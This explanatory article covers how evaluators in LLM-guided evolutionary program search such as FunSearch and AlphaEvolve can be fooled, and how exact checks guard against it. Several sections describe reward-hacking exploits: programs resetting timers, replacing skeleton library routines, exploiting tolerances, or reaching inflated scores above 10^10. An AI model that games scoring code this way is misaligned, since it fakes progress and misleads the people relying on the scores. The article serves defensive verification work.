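# Keeping evaluators trustworthy in LLM-guided evolutionary program search

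## How the search works and how a score can be wrong

LLM-guided evolutionary program search is a method for finding algorithms and mathematical constructions. A large language model (LLM) rewrites a computer program many times, a separate evaluator program runs and scores each version, and the best-scoring versions go back to the model to be rewritten again. In 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which evolved short Python functions. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole code files. Open systems with the same basic design followed, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the one described in *CodeEvolve* (2025). In 2026 Google released AlphaEvolve as a commercial cloud service (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026).

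A run can produce thousands or even millions of programs, far more than anyone will read, so what counts as progress depends on the evaluator, the software that scores them. If the evaluator gives a high score to a program that does not deserve one, the search keeps that program and builds on it.

### One turn of the loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the main loop in six lines of pseudocode. In plain words:

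1. A database holds the programs written so far, each with its scores. The system draws one of them as the parent and a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from the parent's code, the other programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change.
3. The model replies with an edit: a passage to find and a passage to put in its place. Where the code is short, the user can ask for a full rewrite instead.
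4. The system applies the edit to the parent. The result is a candidate program.
5. The evaluator runs the candidate program, checks what comes out and returns one or more scores.
6. The candidate program enters the database with its scores and can now become a parent itself.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the same cycle for OpenEvolve. The number of cycles varies widely. FunSearch drew about a million samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. The cloud version of AlphaEvolve accepts up to 100,000 programs per run, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.

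How strongly does the draw in step 1 favour high scores? FunSearch has an explicit formula, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues give in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, and the system picks cluster *i*, with overall score *s*ᵢ, with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*).

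The temperature *T* sets how strongly the search favours better clusters. At a high temperature, all clusters have similar chances of being drawn, but as *T* nears zero, the best cluster is drawn almost every time. FunSearch lowers *T* as programs accumulate, then resets it and repeats the process. OpenEvolve uses a cruder rule. In the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues used, it makes 70 per cent of its draws from the top fifth of programs and 30 per cent from the rest.

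A rule like this can favour an early success so strongly that every later program is a variation on it. The usual remedy is to split the population into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. OpenEvolve copies the top tenth of each island to its neighbours after every 50 completed programs. Every four hours, FunSearch erases the worse half of its islands and restarts each one from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island.

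### The division of work

An AlphaEvolve user puts comment lines before and after the part of the code that the model may change, which is called the evolve block. The rest of the code stays fixed, including the evaluator, the function that scores the output. For mathematical problems the evaluator is often very simple. If the goal is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluator calls the evolved code to get a graph, checks that the property holds, and returns the graph's size. The scoring function is the part of the evaluator that turns a checked output into a number.

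The model proposes programs that may not work, and the evaluator checks them. In Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve service, the two run on different computers. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* explains that AlphaEvolve proposes programs and receives scores, while the customer hosts and runs the code that computes the scores. Google has no second measurement to compare with the customer's score.

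Many evaluators run quick tests first and slower ones only on the candidates that pass (an evaluation cascade). In much of the mathematical work, the candidate program searches for an object instead of building it directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly ran AlphaEvolve this way, in what they call search mode. Each program has a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One such program can try millions of objects, so a few thousand calls to the model may lead the same scoring function to score billions of them.

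### Measured score and true value

Write the score that the evaluator returns as

*M* = *V* + *E*,

where *V* is the true value, the score that the evaluator's author would assign with full knowledge of what the program does, and *E* is the evaluator's error. For a program whose output is invalid, *V* is whatever a failure deserves and nearly all of a high score is *E*.

*ExpEvolve* (2026) uses an equation of this form for evaluators with random noise, with *E* drawn from a normal distribution. Timing a program on a busy machine produces this kind of noise. Most evaluators in this field are deterministic, though, and Google Cloud tells customers to make sure theirs are, so that the same code and input always give the same score. That is sound advice, but it doesn't make *E* zero. A deterministic evaluator with a flaw returns the same wrong score every time, so running it again only makes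 the score look confirmed.

The search picks parents, and finally a winner, by *M*. A program can reach the top with a high *V* or a high *E*, and usually has some of both. The winner's error is therefore positive on average, even if errors average zero across all candidates.

The effect of error is easiest to calculate in the extreme case where all candidate programs are equally good and their scores differ only because of error. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.01, the largest of 1,000 errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the highest score overstates that program's value by about 0.032. For 1,000,000 candidates, the figure is 4.86 standard deviations, or about 0.049. Testing a thousand times as many candidates therefore increases the overstatement by only about half.

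Small scoring errors matter because the differences between top results can be tiny. In one standard benchmark, the goal is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result in Ishibashi and colleagues' comparison is 2.6340 and AlphaEvolve's is 2.6358, a difference of 0.0018. An evaluator with random errors of just 0.001 would produce a larger gap than that among the scores of 1,000 equally good programs.

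Real candidates differ in quality. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ²_V and σ²_E, and a program scores *d* above the average, then error accounts for an expected *d* × σ²_E / (σ²_V + σ²_E) of its lead. With equal variances, that is half the lead. As the search approaches the best achievable value, the good candidates' true values get closer together, so σ²_V shrinks and error accounts for more of the difference between their scores.

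Normally distributed errors are a milder problem than exploits, which are ways for a candidate program to score highly without doing what the evaluator's author wanted. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, an error of 0.1 is ten standard deviations out, too rare for any search to encounter. Exploits have no such limit, and some of Ishibashi and colleagues' runs recorded scores above 10¹⁰ on the circle problem.

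A search can also find exploits that are very rare. If one candidate program in 10,000 contains an exploit, the chance that 10,000 independent candidates include at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. The table shows both calculations.

| Candidate programs | Average overstatement by the best, errors of 0.01 | Chance of at least one exploit, rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
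| 1,000 | 0.032 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.044 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.049 | practically certain |

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and treating candidates as independent is a simplification. In a real run, candidates descend from one another, and one model may produce the same trick repeatedly while another never does. Even so, an evaluator that is right about 9,999 programs in 10,000 is excellent for grading one program but close to useless for a search that keeps the highest score out of 100,000.

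### Why inheritance makes it worse

When an evolutionary search selects a program that scored well by luck, that program becomes a parent, so the mistake can affect later programs too. If someone just picks a lucky program from a list, the mistake happens once, and they can discover it by scoring the program again or trying it out.

Random noise in a score does not pass to the offspring, because each child's score has its own noise. The parent's inflated score stays in the database, so the search keeps sampling that parent more often than it should. This wastes effort, but the error does not build up from one generation to the next. An exploit, however, is part of the code, so the child inherits it. The prompt also presents it as a model to follow. FunSearch, for example, shows the LLM two earlier versions of a function in ascending order of score and asks for the next one. If a variant of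 the exploit scores higher still, selection favours it, and the search starts optimising the error.

An exploit can take over an island quickly. In an invented example, an island has a hundred legitimate clusters that all score 1 and one exploit that scores 2. Under FunSearch's formula, with a temperature of 0.1, the exploit has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of each legitimate cluster and gets 99.5 per cent of the draws.

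Islands delay the spread of an exploit but do not stop it. Suppose there are ten islands, and one holds an exploit that outscores every legitimate program. That island survives the next reset, which erases five others. Each erased island restarts from a randomly chosen survivor, so on average one restarts from the exploit. If every reset matches the average, the number of islands with the exploit grows from one to two, four, eight and then ten. Those four resets take sixteen hours on FunSearch's schedule.

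Ishibashi and colleagues make the same argument in words, and conclude that a single inflated score can leave the rest of a search "effectively meaningless". Their own results show less damage. Nothing removed exploits during the runs that produced scores above 10¹⁰. Yet after the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best remaining packing scored 2.63599, matching the best from the runs in which a second AI agent screened out exploits. Perhaps the islands kept enough lineages free of exploits, or perhaps the exploits appeared late, but two runs per setting are too few to tell. The inheritance argument explains what selection tends to do with an exploit, but how much the exploit harms a given search has to be measured.

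### Four kinds of failure

Evaluator errors have different causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another. It helps to separate four kinds.

Numerical error arises because standard floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest, so a formula that is correct on paper can give a wrong result in the machine. For example, a hypothetical evaluator that checks for a positive number *x* with 1 + *x* = 1 would accept 10⁻¹⁷ because the sum rounds to 1, even though no such number exists. Ordinary programs rarely use such values, but a search will if they raise the score.

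Other evaluators only approximate their constraints, because the exact condition is often too slow or too strict to test. They may allow a small violation, called the tolerance, or check a condition at only some of the points where it should hold. A check that lets some invalid outputs through in this way is called a leaky verifier. Suppose discs must not overlap, but the tolerance is 0.001. A program could then pass by returning discs that all overlap by 0.0009. Georgiev and colleagues met this problem with requirements such as positivity, which their evaluators approximated with discrete versions. A penalty can also fail to enforce a constraint. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that when the objective is score minus weight times penalty, a low weight lets a program gain more by breaking the constraint than it loses to the penalty.

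A score can also be wrong because a program affects the scoring code or omits a requirement that nobody checks. For example, a program that should sort a list quickly might reset the timer to zero, or return the list unsorted if the evaluator checks only its length. The evolve block doesn't fully protect the scoring code, because it limits which lines the model can edit but not what those lines do when they run. In a language like Python, one part of a program can alter another while both are running. Even careful people can miss requirements. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering constraints that surfaced only as they experimented. Most of these systems have sandboxes and time limits, which protect the machine from programs that crash or never stop but don't make the scores correct.

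The last kind is fitting to the test cases. The evaluator can be perfectly accurate about the cases it runs, but the user wants a program that also works on other cases, and *V* is the performance on all of them. For example, a route planner that faces the same twenty maps in every evaluation could store the best route for each. Even if no program stores answers, selection alone will raise the best score above *V*. If a program succeeds on 80 per cent of all possible cases, its success rate on a random sample of 1,600 has a standard deviation of 0.01, the figure in the calculation above. Among 1,000 programs of that quality whose failures are independent, the best will score about 83 per cent. On held-out data, meaning test cases that played no part in the search, it will score about 80 per cent.

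## FunSearch, 2023: short functions and exact checks

FunSearch avoids many of these failures because its model writes only a small part of the program. Google DeepMind (2023) announced it on 14 December, along with a record in pure mathematics that anyone can confirm with whole-number arithmetic. FunSearch also produced new rules for packing items into bins. The evaluator counts the bins correctly every time, but the score can still be misleading because it comes from a small sample of packing problems.

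### A fixed program with one gap

The user writes a complete program except for one short function, and the LLM writes only that function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the fixed part the skeleton. In their mathematical problems, the LLM writes a priority function, which takes one possible element of the object being built and returns a number. The skeleton computes the priority of every element, then goes through the elements from highest to lowest priority, adding each one that breaks no rule and skipping the rest.

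The evolved function sets the order in which elements are considered, and trusted code decides which ones to accept. Even a priority function that returns random numbers still produces a valid object, though probably a small one. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) call such problems "hard-soft" in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*. The model's function can be imprecise because rigorous code checks each element before accepting it.

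The FunSearch paper justifies the skeleton mainly as a way to improve the search. The model works only on the part that matters, so it has fewer chances to break the rest of the program. In one experiment, the researchers asked for code that lists all the elements in order, instead of a priority function that rates them one at a time. None of those runs found the full-size target object, while two of the five runs with the priority function did.

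### Checking a cap set by hand

The record concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of vectors with *n* entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3 (that is, to a vector whose entries are all multiples of 3). Mathematicians want the largest possible cap set for each *n*, and know its exact size only up to *n* = 6.

In two dimensions there are nine vectors. The set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) contains four different triples:

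- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

No sum is (0,0), so this is a cap set.

The skeleton gets the same guarantee from pairs. For any two distinct vectors *a* and *b*, exactly one vector completes a zero sum, namely −*a* − *b* modulo 3. Each time the skeleton adds a vector, it pairs it with every vector already in the set and rules out the one that would complete each pair. FunSearch starts from a priority function that returns 0 for everything, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order. In two dimensions, that gives:

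1. The skeleton adds (0,0). There is nothing to pair it with.
2. It adds (0,1) and rules out (0,2).
3. It adds (1,0) and rules out (2,0) and (2,2).
4. It adds (1,1) and rules out (2,1) and (1,2). No vectors remain.

This is the set from the hand check, and the function that built it contains no mathematical idea. In *n* dimensions the same function produces all 2ⁿ vectors of 0s and 1s, so the search in dimension 8 starts from a valid cap set of 256 vectors. The previous record in that dimension was 496, and FunSearch reached 512.

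To certify a set of 512 vectors, a program computes the completing vector for each of the 130,816 pairs and checks whether it is in the set, which takes a computer a moment. Every number involved is a small integer, so there is no rounding and no tolerance to exploit. If the test is coded correctly, the error *E* is zero for every candidate, so the search cannot select for it. Only 4 of the 140 runs reached 512. A noisy score would make the best of 140 runs suspect, but with an exact check the other 136 have no bearing on whether the set is valid.

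The researchers also studied the evolved function and derived a direct description of the set as four groups of 128 vectors, with a rule for each group. A sceptic can rebuild the set from that description without running any of the model's code.

The check doesn't show that the result is important or that 512 is the maximum in dimension 8. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, accepts that FunSearch helped find larger solutions than anyone had before, but calls the excitement unwarranted and the contribution to mathematics "not unusually great". Fawzi (2026), one of the system's developers, still lists dimension 8 as open in the slides *FUNSEARCH*.

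### What the trusted code has to get right

The main paper shows a simplified cap set program with two safeguards: the skeleton skips forbidden vectors, and the evaluator then tests the finished set again. In the full version, given in Romera-Paredes and colleagues' supplement, the evaluator only returns the size of the set, so validity depends entirely on the step that rules out vectors.

That step is correct, and no number that a priority function returns can make it fail. The function's code could, however, because it runs in the same Python process as the skeleton. For example, it could replace the library routine that the skeleton uses to find forbidden vectors with one that finds none. The skeleton would then add all 6,561 vectors in dimension 8, and the evaluator would report that number as the score. The paper and supplement describe no such program. A score that high would be easy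 to spot, but a program that let through only a few forbidden vectors would not be. A separate checker that receives only the finished list would catch both programs.

The skeleton can also contain mathematics that is harder to get right. To improve the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension, the researchers searched for admissible sets, which are collections of vectors used to combine small cap sets into large ones. Their best results came from symmetric admissible sets, which they encoded with seven symbols, each standing for a block of three entries. The skeleton checks triples of symbols against a table of 35 forbidden combinations. If the table had omitted one, the search could have built invalid sets and scored them highly.

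The researchers therefore proved that the symbol test guarantees a valid admissible set. Their proof covers the 49 permitted combinations out of 84 possible ones. The largest set they found has 237,984 vectors and raised the lower bound from 2.2180 before FunSearch to 2.2202. Testing each of its about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ triples directly would take a huge amount of computation, but the proof means that testing the much shorter encoded list is enough.

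### Running, discarding and combining scores

FunSearch typically draws about a million samples, using 15 processes that request functions from the model and about 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. Finding one of the larger admissible sets took about two million samples. Each evaluator has a limit of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory for cap sets, and 300 seconds and 5 GB for bin packing.

The evaluator runs each program in a sandbox that blocks internet access and enforces the limits. It discards programs that crash, exceed a limit or return an invalid object. It also rejects any function that calls one of the earlier versions shown in the prompt, presumably to stop the model from resubmitting an old function in a new wrapper.

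FunSearch scores most functions on several inputs, such as different values of *n*, and combines the scores with an aggregation function such as the mean. The pseudocode in the supplement stores any program that passes at least one test, along with only the scores from the tests it passed. It does not specify how the aggregation function treats the missing scores.

This could matter in bin packing, where the score is minus the number of bins used. Suppose one test needs 50 bins and another needs 60. A program that completes both averages −55. If the mean covers only completed tests, a program that crashes on the second averages −50 and ranks higher. Giving every failed test the worst possible score, or discarding the program, prevents programs from ranking higher by crashing.

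### Bin packing and the limits of a sample

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The evolved function gives each bin a priority, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest. Since the skeleton passes it only bins with enough room, no function can overfill one.

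The number of bins used for a given list of items can be counted exactly, like the size of a cap set. But users need a rule that packs new lists well, so the risk is overfitting to the test cases.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used separate data for the search, for choosing a winner and for the final test. For the OR family of problems, they evolved functions on 20 lists of 120 items, with item sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. They chose the best function on 20 new lists of 250 items, then tested it on four public benchmark sets. For a second family, they drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles those found in many real scheduling problems. They evolved functions on five lists of 5,000 items and chose the winner on another five lists of the same length.

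The table compares the results with two standard rules. First fit puts an item in the first bin with room for it, and best fit puts the item in the bin where it will leave the least space. The percentages show how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, which an online rule usually cannot reach.

| Test set | Lists × items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
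| OR1 | 20 × 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 20 × 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 20 × 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 20 × 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 5 × 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 5 × 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 1 × 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The OR1 result would be weak evidence by itself. A list of 120 items needs about 48 bins, so an advantage of 0.51 percentage points over best fit is about a quarter of a bin per list, or five bins over all twenty lists. The results on larger lists are much stronger evidence. On OR4 the evolved rule saves about ten bins per list. The search never used a list nearly that long, so a function that had merely memorised its training lists would not achieve this saving.

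The researchers repeated the Weibull search ten times, and every run beat both standard rules, so a lucky run does not explain those results either. The average excess on lists of 10,000 items was 0.44 per cent, slightly worse than the 0.32 per cent in the table but far below best fit's 3.90 per cent.

The search and test lists differ only in length. The item sizes come from the same distribution and the bins have the same capacity, so the results are weak evidence of performance on other kinds of items. The best OR function contains fixed numbers that suit these lists. It rates a bin by the space left after adding the item, with cut-offs at 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 21. It gives a low rating to most gaps that are too small for the smallest item, which has size 20, and a higher rating to any gap above 21.

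Doubling every item size and the bin capacity gives the same problem in different units, and best fit makes the same choices. The smallest item now has size 40, but the evolved function still treats a gap of 30 as useful space, although no item can fit there. How much this would worsen the packing is unknown, but the function is clearly a rule for these item sizes and not for bin packing in general. Average performance also doesn't guarantee how well the function will do on the worst list of items.

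The researchers blocked one route to overfitting. They evolved the Weibull functions on 5,000 items and tested them on 10,000, so they excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins. That number reveals the length of the list, and evolution could fit functions to that length. The score would not have shown this problem, so someone had to realise that the rule should not depend on that input.

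### The reimplementation by Ellenberg and colleagues

In 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the original paper, and four colleagues released a version of FunSearch for mathematicians without large computing resources. It can evolve functions of any type, whereas the original was built around priority functions. It also runs evaluations in parallel on a single machine and inspects code before running it.

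According to the documentation in *Funsearch*, the code repository published by kitft, the inspection by default allows a program to import only a few packages, such as numpy and math, and blocks calls to functions that open files or execute arbitrary text as code. This removes some easy ways to cheat, such as reading answers from disk. The documentation also warns that "there are many ways around the security implemented here". A list of banned names may not stop a program from replacing a numpy routine that the skeleton relies on. The more secure of the two sandboxes does not support parallel evaluation.

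Kitft adds the scores from all inputs. For cap sets, this fixes the problem of missing tests, because a program that fails in one dimension loses the points for that dimension. For a negative score like the negated bin count, a plain sum would make the problem worse.

More flexible functions also need more safeguards in the skeleton. Ellenberg and colleagues tried this on the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a square grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. In one version, the evolved function takes the points chosen so far and returns the next one. It can return the same point forever or one outside the grid, so the researchers had to skip bad points and cap their number. The results were still worse than with ordinary priority functions.

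Another experiment shows how much a score depends on the skeleton. Here the skeleton removes points from a full grid until no isosceles triangles remain, instead of adding points to an empty one. Every result is valid, but on a 32 × 32 grid one evolved function left only 8 points, compared with 46 for a function that ranked points to add. On average, removing points at random worked better than using the evolved functions. An exact check establishes that an object is valid and how large it is, but a low score may be due to the skeleton rather than the function.

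Because the skeleton accepts any grid size, the researchers could test functions on grids that the search had not used. Functions evolved on one size did better than random priorities on much larger grids. Evolving on several sizes at once brought no further improvement, except when the researchers joined the opposite edges of the grid. In a related task, a function evolved on a 16 × 16 grid worked much better on even sizes than on odd ones. A test on sizes 20, 30 and 40 would have missed this difference, and the researchers advise against choosing test sizes at regular intervals.

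They also ran the cap set problem in dimension 8 with seven models, eight times each, on a small budget. The best result was 448 vectors. They point out that the record-breaking program may be in the training data of any model trained after the original paper was published. If a later run produces 512 vectors, the integer test can still verify the set, but passing it won't show whether the search discovered the set or the model reproduced it from training data.

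### Where the design stops working

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that registers small improvements, and a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. They cite theorem proving as a poor fit, because it is unclear how to score a proof that is only partly right.

Evaluation has to be fast because the search needs so many samples. If every program used its full 30 seconds, 140 evaluators would take about two and a half days to test a million programs, and if each program took an hour, they would need nearly ten months. Replacing a slow evaluator with a quick approximation brings back the errors that the cap set test avoids.

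FunSearch also ranks programs by a single number, so a user with two goals has to combine them. When the researchers wanted a more readable version of a function that built an admissible set in 12 dimensions, they subtracted 10⁻⁶ from the size of the set for each vector that had a high priority but did not make it into the set. The space has only 531,441 vectors, so the total penalty can never exceed 0.54. That is less than the value of one vector, so a program could not raise its score by giving up part of the set. When goals conflict, such as speed and accuracy, no weight gives this guarantee, and the user has to decide how much of one to trade for the other.

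FunSearch evolves short functions, and among programs with identical scores it favours the shorter ones, which are easier to read and have less room for stored answers. But many useful programs can't be reduced to a few lines inside a fixed procedure, and for some problems nobody can write a skeleton that turns every possible output into a valid object. AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite whole files, doesn't have this guarantee, so its evaluators have to check for invalid objects that a FunSearch skeleton would never build.

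## AlphaEvolve, 2025: what stood behind each reported result

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 with results ranging from pure algebra to the scheduling of its own data centres. Novikov and colleagues describe them all in one white paper, and the same loop of rewriting and scoring produced them, but the evidence behind them varies widely. Anyone can check the two best-known mathematical results with exact arithmetic, but readers cannot repeat the simulations, tests and reviews behind the engineering results and must rely on Google's account of them.

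### What changed for the evaluator

FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve files with hundreds of lines. The extra freedom helps. AlphaEvolve did worse when it could change only the error formula in a matrix multiplication program than when it could change the whole file. But the extra freedom also means that the evaluator must catch every invalid object itself.

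The evaluator also has more time than in FunSearch, where each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples, so it can use around 100 compute-hours, spread over many machines, to evaluate each program. A cascade of quicker tests can remove weak programs first. The evaluator can therefore often measure the real quantity, such as running time on an actual chip, instead of an approximation.

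In search mode, a program often starts from the best object that earlier programs found and tries to improve it, so programs can inherit objects as well as code. If the evaluator wrongly accepts an object, later programs start from it, even if they share no code with the program that made it.

AlphaEvolve can optimise several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues find that extra scores often improve results even when the user cares about only one, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples. A second score can also expose a cheat, such as a program that runs fast because it gives wrong answers. But each extra score adds code that may contain a flaw.

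A language model can supply some of the scores. If a user wants simple programs, for instance, a separate model can grade simplicity, and AlphaEvolve can add that grade to the other scores or use it to discard programs. Such grades can't be checked against an exact definition, and the wording of the code may sway the model. The white paper credits none of its headline results to such grades, and the developers write that they have not optimised AlphaEvolve for evaluation by language models.

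### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

By the textbook definition, multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the product is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

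The scheme has the form

*AB* = Σₛ *L*ₛ(*A*) *R*ₛ(*B*) *P*ₛ, with *s* running from 1 to 48.

Here *L*ₛ(*A*) and *R*ₛ(*B*) are weighted sums of the entries of *A* and *B* respectively, and *P*ₛ is a fixed matrix of weights that sets how much of their product is added to each entry of the answer. Only the 48 products of an *L* and an *R* count as multiplications. Mathematicians call such a formula a decomposition of the matrix multiplication tensor, and the number of terms is its rank. Each term has 16 + 16 + 16 weights, so the scheme is a list of 2,304 numbers.

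Checking the scheme involves every combination of one entry of *A*, one entry of *B* and one entry of the answer. For each of these 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, the checker adds up the weights with which the product of the first two entries contributes to the third. The total must be 1 in the 64 combinations where the product belongs in that entry of the answer, and 0 in the other 4,032. For example, *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ must appear once in the top left entry of the answer, and *a*₁₁*b*₂₁ must cancel out everywhere. If all 4,096 equations hold, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices, so testing it on examples is unnecessary.

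The evolved programs search for the weights by gradient descent, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the error. This produces weights such as 0.4997, with which the equations almost hold. The evaluator therefore rounds every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer, after which the equations either hold exactly or fail. Products of three such weights are multiples of 1/8, which a computer stores without rounding error as long as they are small.

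It would be risky to skip the rounding and accept a tiny error instead, because some formulas can be approximated as closely as one likes with fewer terms than any exact version needs. A simple example uses cubes:

3*x*²*y* ≈ ((*x* + ε*y*)³ − *x*³) / ε.

The error is 3ε*xy*² + ε²*y*³, which shrinks towards zero with ε. No exact formula with two cubes exists, because a combination of two cubes either splits into three different linear factors or is a multiple of one cube, while *x*²*y* contains the factor *x* exactly twice. Matrix multiplication also has approximate schemes of this kind, and a search that tolerated small errors could report one as a record. The weights in these schemes grow without limit as the error shrinks, and rounding would generally ruin the schemes.

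The rounding also protects the result from changes to the program's own error formula. In the run that found the 48-multiplication scheme, AlphaEvolve rewrote that formula extensively, adding random noise to the target, a penalty for weights far from integers and half-integers, and another for large weights. If the evaluator had relied on the program's reported error, a change to the formula could easily have improved the score without improving the scheme. Novikov and colleagues instead scored each program by the lowest rank it reached and by how many of its random starts reached that rank.

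Restricting the search to half-integers keeps its results exact, but it can't find schemes that need other numbers. Of 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known rank in 14, matched it in 38 and fell short in two. For multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 9 matrix, it needed 108 multiplications, while the record, set by A. V. Smirnov, was 104. Smirnov asks in the paper's title whether the record scheme is "irreducibly irrational". If it is, no search restricted to half-integers could have found it. The other shortfall was for 6 × 6 matrices, and the researchers report that they often ran out of memory on sizes beyond 5 × 5.

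Outsiders soon repeated the 4 × 4 check. A user in the Lean community's chat archive reports confirming the formula with sympy, a program for symbolic algebra. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* supplies worksheets that build the formula and verify it in another algebra system. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets the next target, 47 multiplications, as an open problem. Its rules forbid decimals, so a solver must write 1/2 instead of 0.5.

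### The 593rd sphere

The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, which is how many coins fit around another coin of the same size. In 11 dimensions the exact value is unknown. The best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

An arrangement is either valid or invalid, which gives a search no direction, so it needs a measure of how wrong an arrangement is. Each outer sphere's centre *c*ᵢ lies at distance 2 from the origin, and two outer spheres overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. The penalty adds up the shortfalls:

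*C* = Σ max(0, 2 − |*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ|), over all pairs *i* < *j*.

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses the same penalty and credits the idea to AlphaEvolve. A valid arrangement has *C* = 0, but a very small *C* does not prove that an arrangement is valid, because the spheres may still overlap slightly. Even a computed zero does not quite guarantee validity, because the nearest number below 2 in standard floating-point arithmetic is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ away, and the computer may record a smaller shortfall as zero.

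The evidence for the record is instead an exact list of 593 nonzero points with integer coordinates. The smallest distance between any two of the points is at least as large as the greatest distance of any point from the origin. Novikov and colleagues prove that any list with this property gives a valid arrangement. The points need not lie at distance 2 from the origin, since only their directions matter.

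The proof is short. Take two of the points, *x* and *y*, with *x* no longer than *y*. The condition gives

|*x* − *y*|² ≥ |*y*|².

Expanding the left side gives |*x*|² + |*y*|² − 2*x*·*y* ≥ |*y*|², and therefore

2*x*·*y* ≤ |*x*|² ≤ |*x*||*y*|.

The cosine of the angle θ between them is *x*·*y* / (|*x*||*y*|), which is at most 1/2, so θ is at least 60 degrees. Sphere centres placed in these two directions at distance 2 from the origin are 4 sin(θ/2) apart. That is at least 2, so the spheres don't overlap.

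The vectors (2,0) and (1,2) give a small example. Their squared lengths are 4 and 5, and their difference, (1,−2), has squared length 5, so the condition holds with equality. The cosine is 2 / (2√5) ≈ 0.447 and the angle is about 63.4 degrees, as the proof requires. The test only compares 5 with 5, without computing a square root.

For 593 points there are 175,528 pairs, each requiring the same comparison of integers. The one remaining risk is overflow, because many numerical libraries store integers in 64 bits, and squaring a number above about 3 billion then gives a wrong value. *GigaEvo* (2025) describes an open system that applies a similar test in dimension 12. The system avoids overflow by using Python's integers, which can be as long as necessary. It also requires all points to be equally far from the origin, a stricter condition than AlphaEvolve's.

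This test never accepts an invalid arrangement, but it can reject a valid one, so a search that relies on it may miss a record but won't claim a false one. For example, if (2,0) is replaced with (6,0), the angle between the pair stays the same, but the pair now fails because the squared distance is 29 and the longer point's squared length is 36. Some valid arrangements fail whichever points are chosen to represent them. Six coins around a coin must sit exactly 60 degrees apart, and no two points with integer coordinates in the plane form that angle with the origin, so the test can never prove more than five there.

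### Sets, step functions and packings

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems, not counting matrix multiplication. They report that it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. They published the new constructions with code to check them, but exact integer arithmetic is not enough to check every one.

One of the strongest results concerns sums and differences. For a set *U* of whole numbers that includes zero, count the distinct values of *u* + *v* and of *u* − *v*, where *u* and *v* are in *U*. If the number of differences is at most 2 max(*U*) + 1, a known theorem uses the two counts and max(*U*), the largest element, to give a lower bound on a constant in number theory. AlphaEvolve found a set of 54,265 numbers that raised this bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584. The counts are exact. Only the final step,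 a ratio of logarithms, needs rounding, and the rounding error in a standard calculation is far too small to affect the result.

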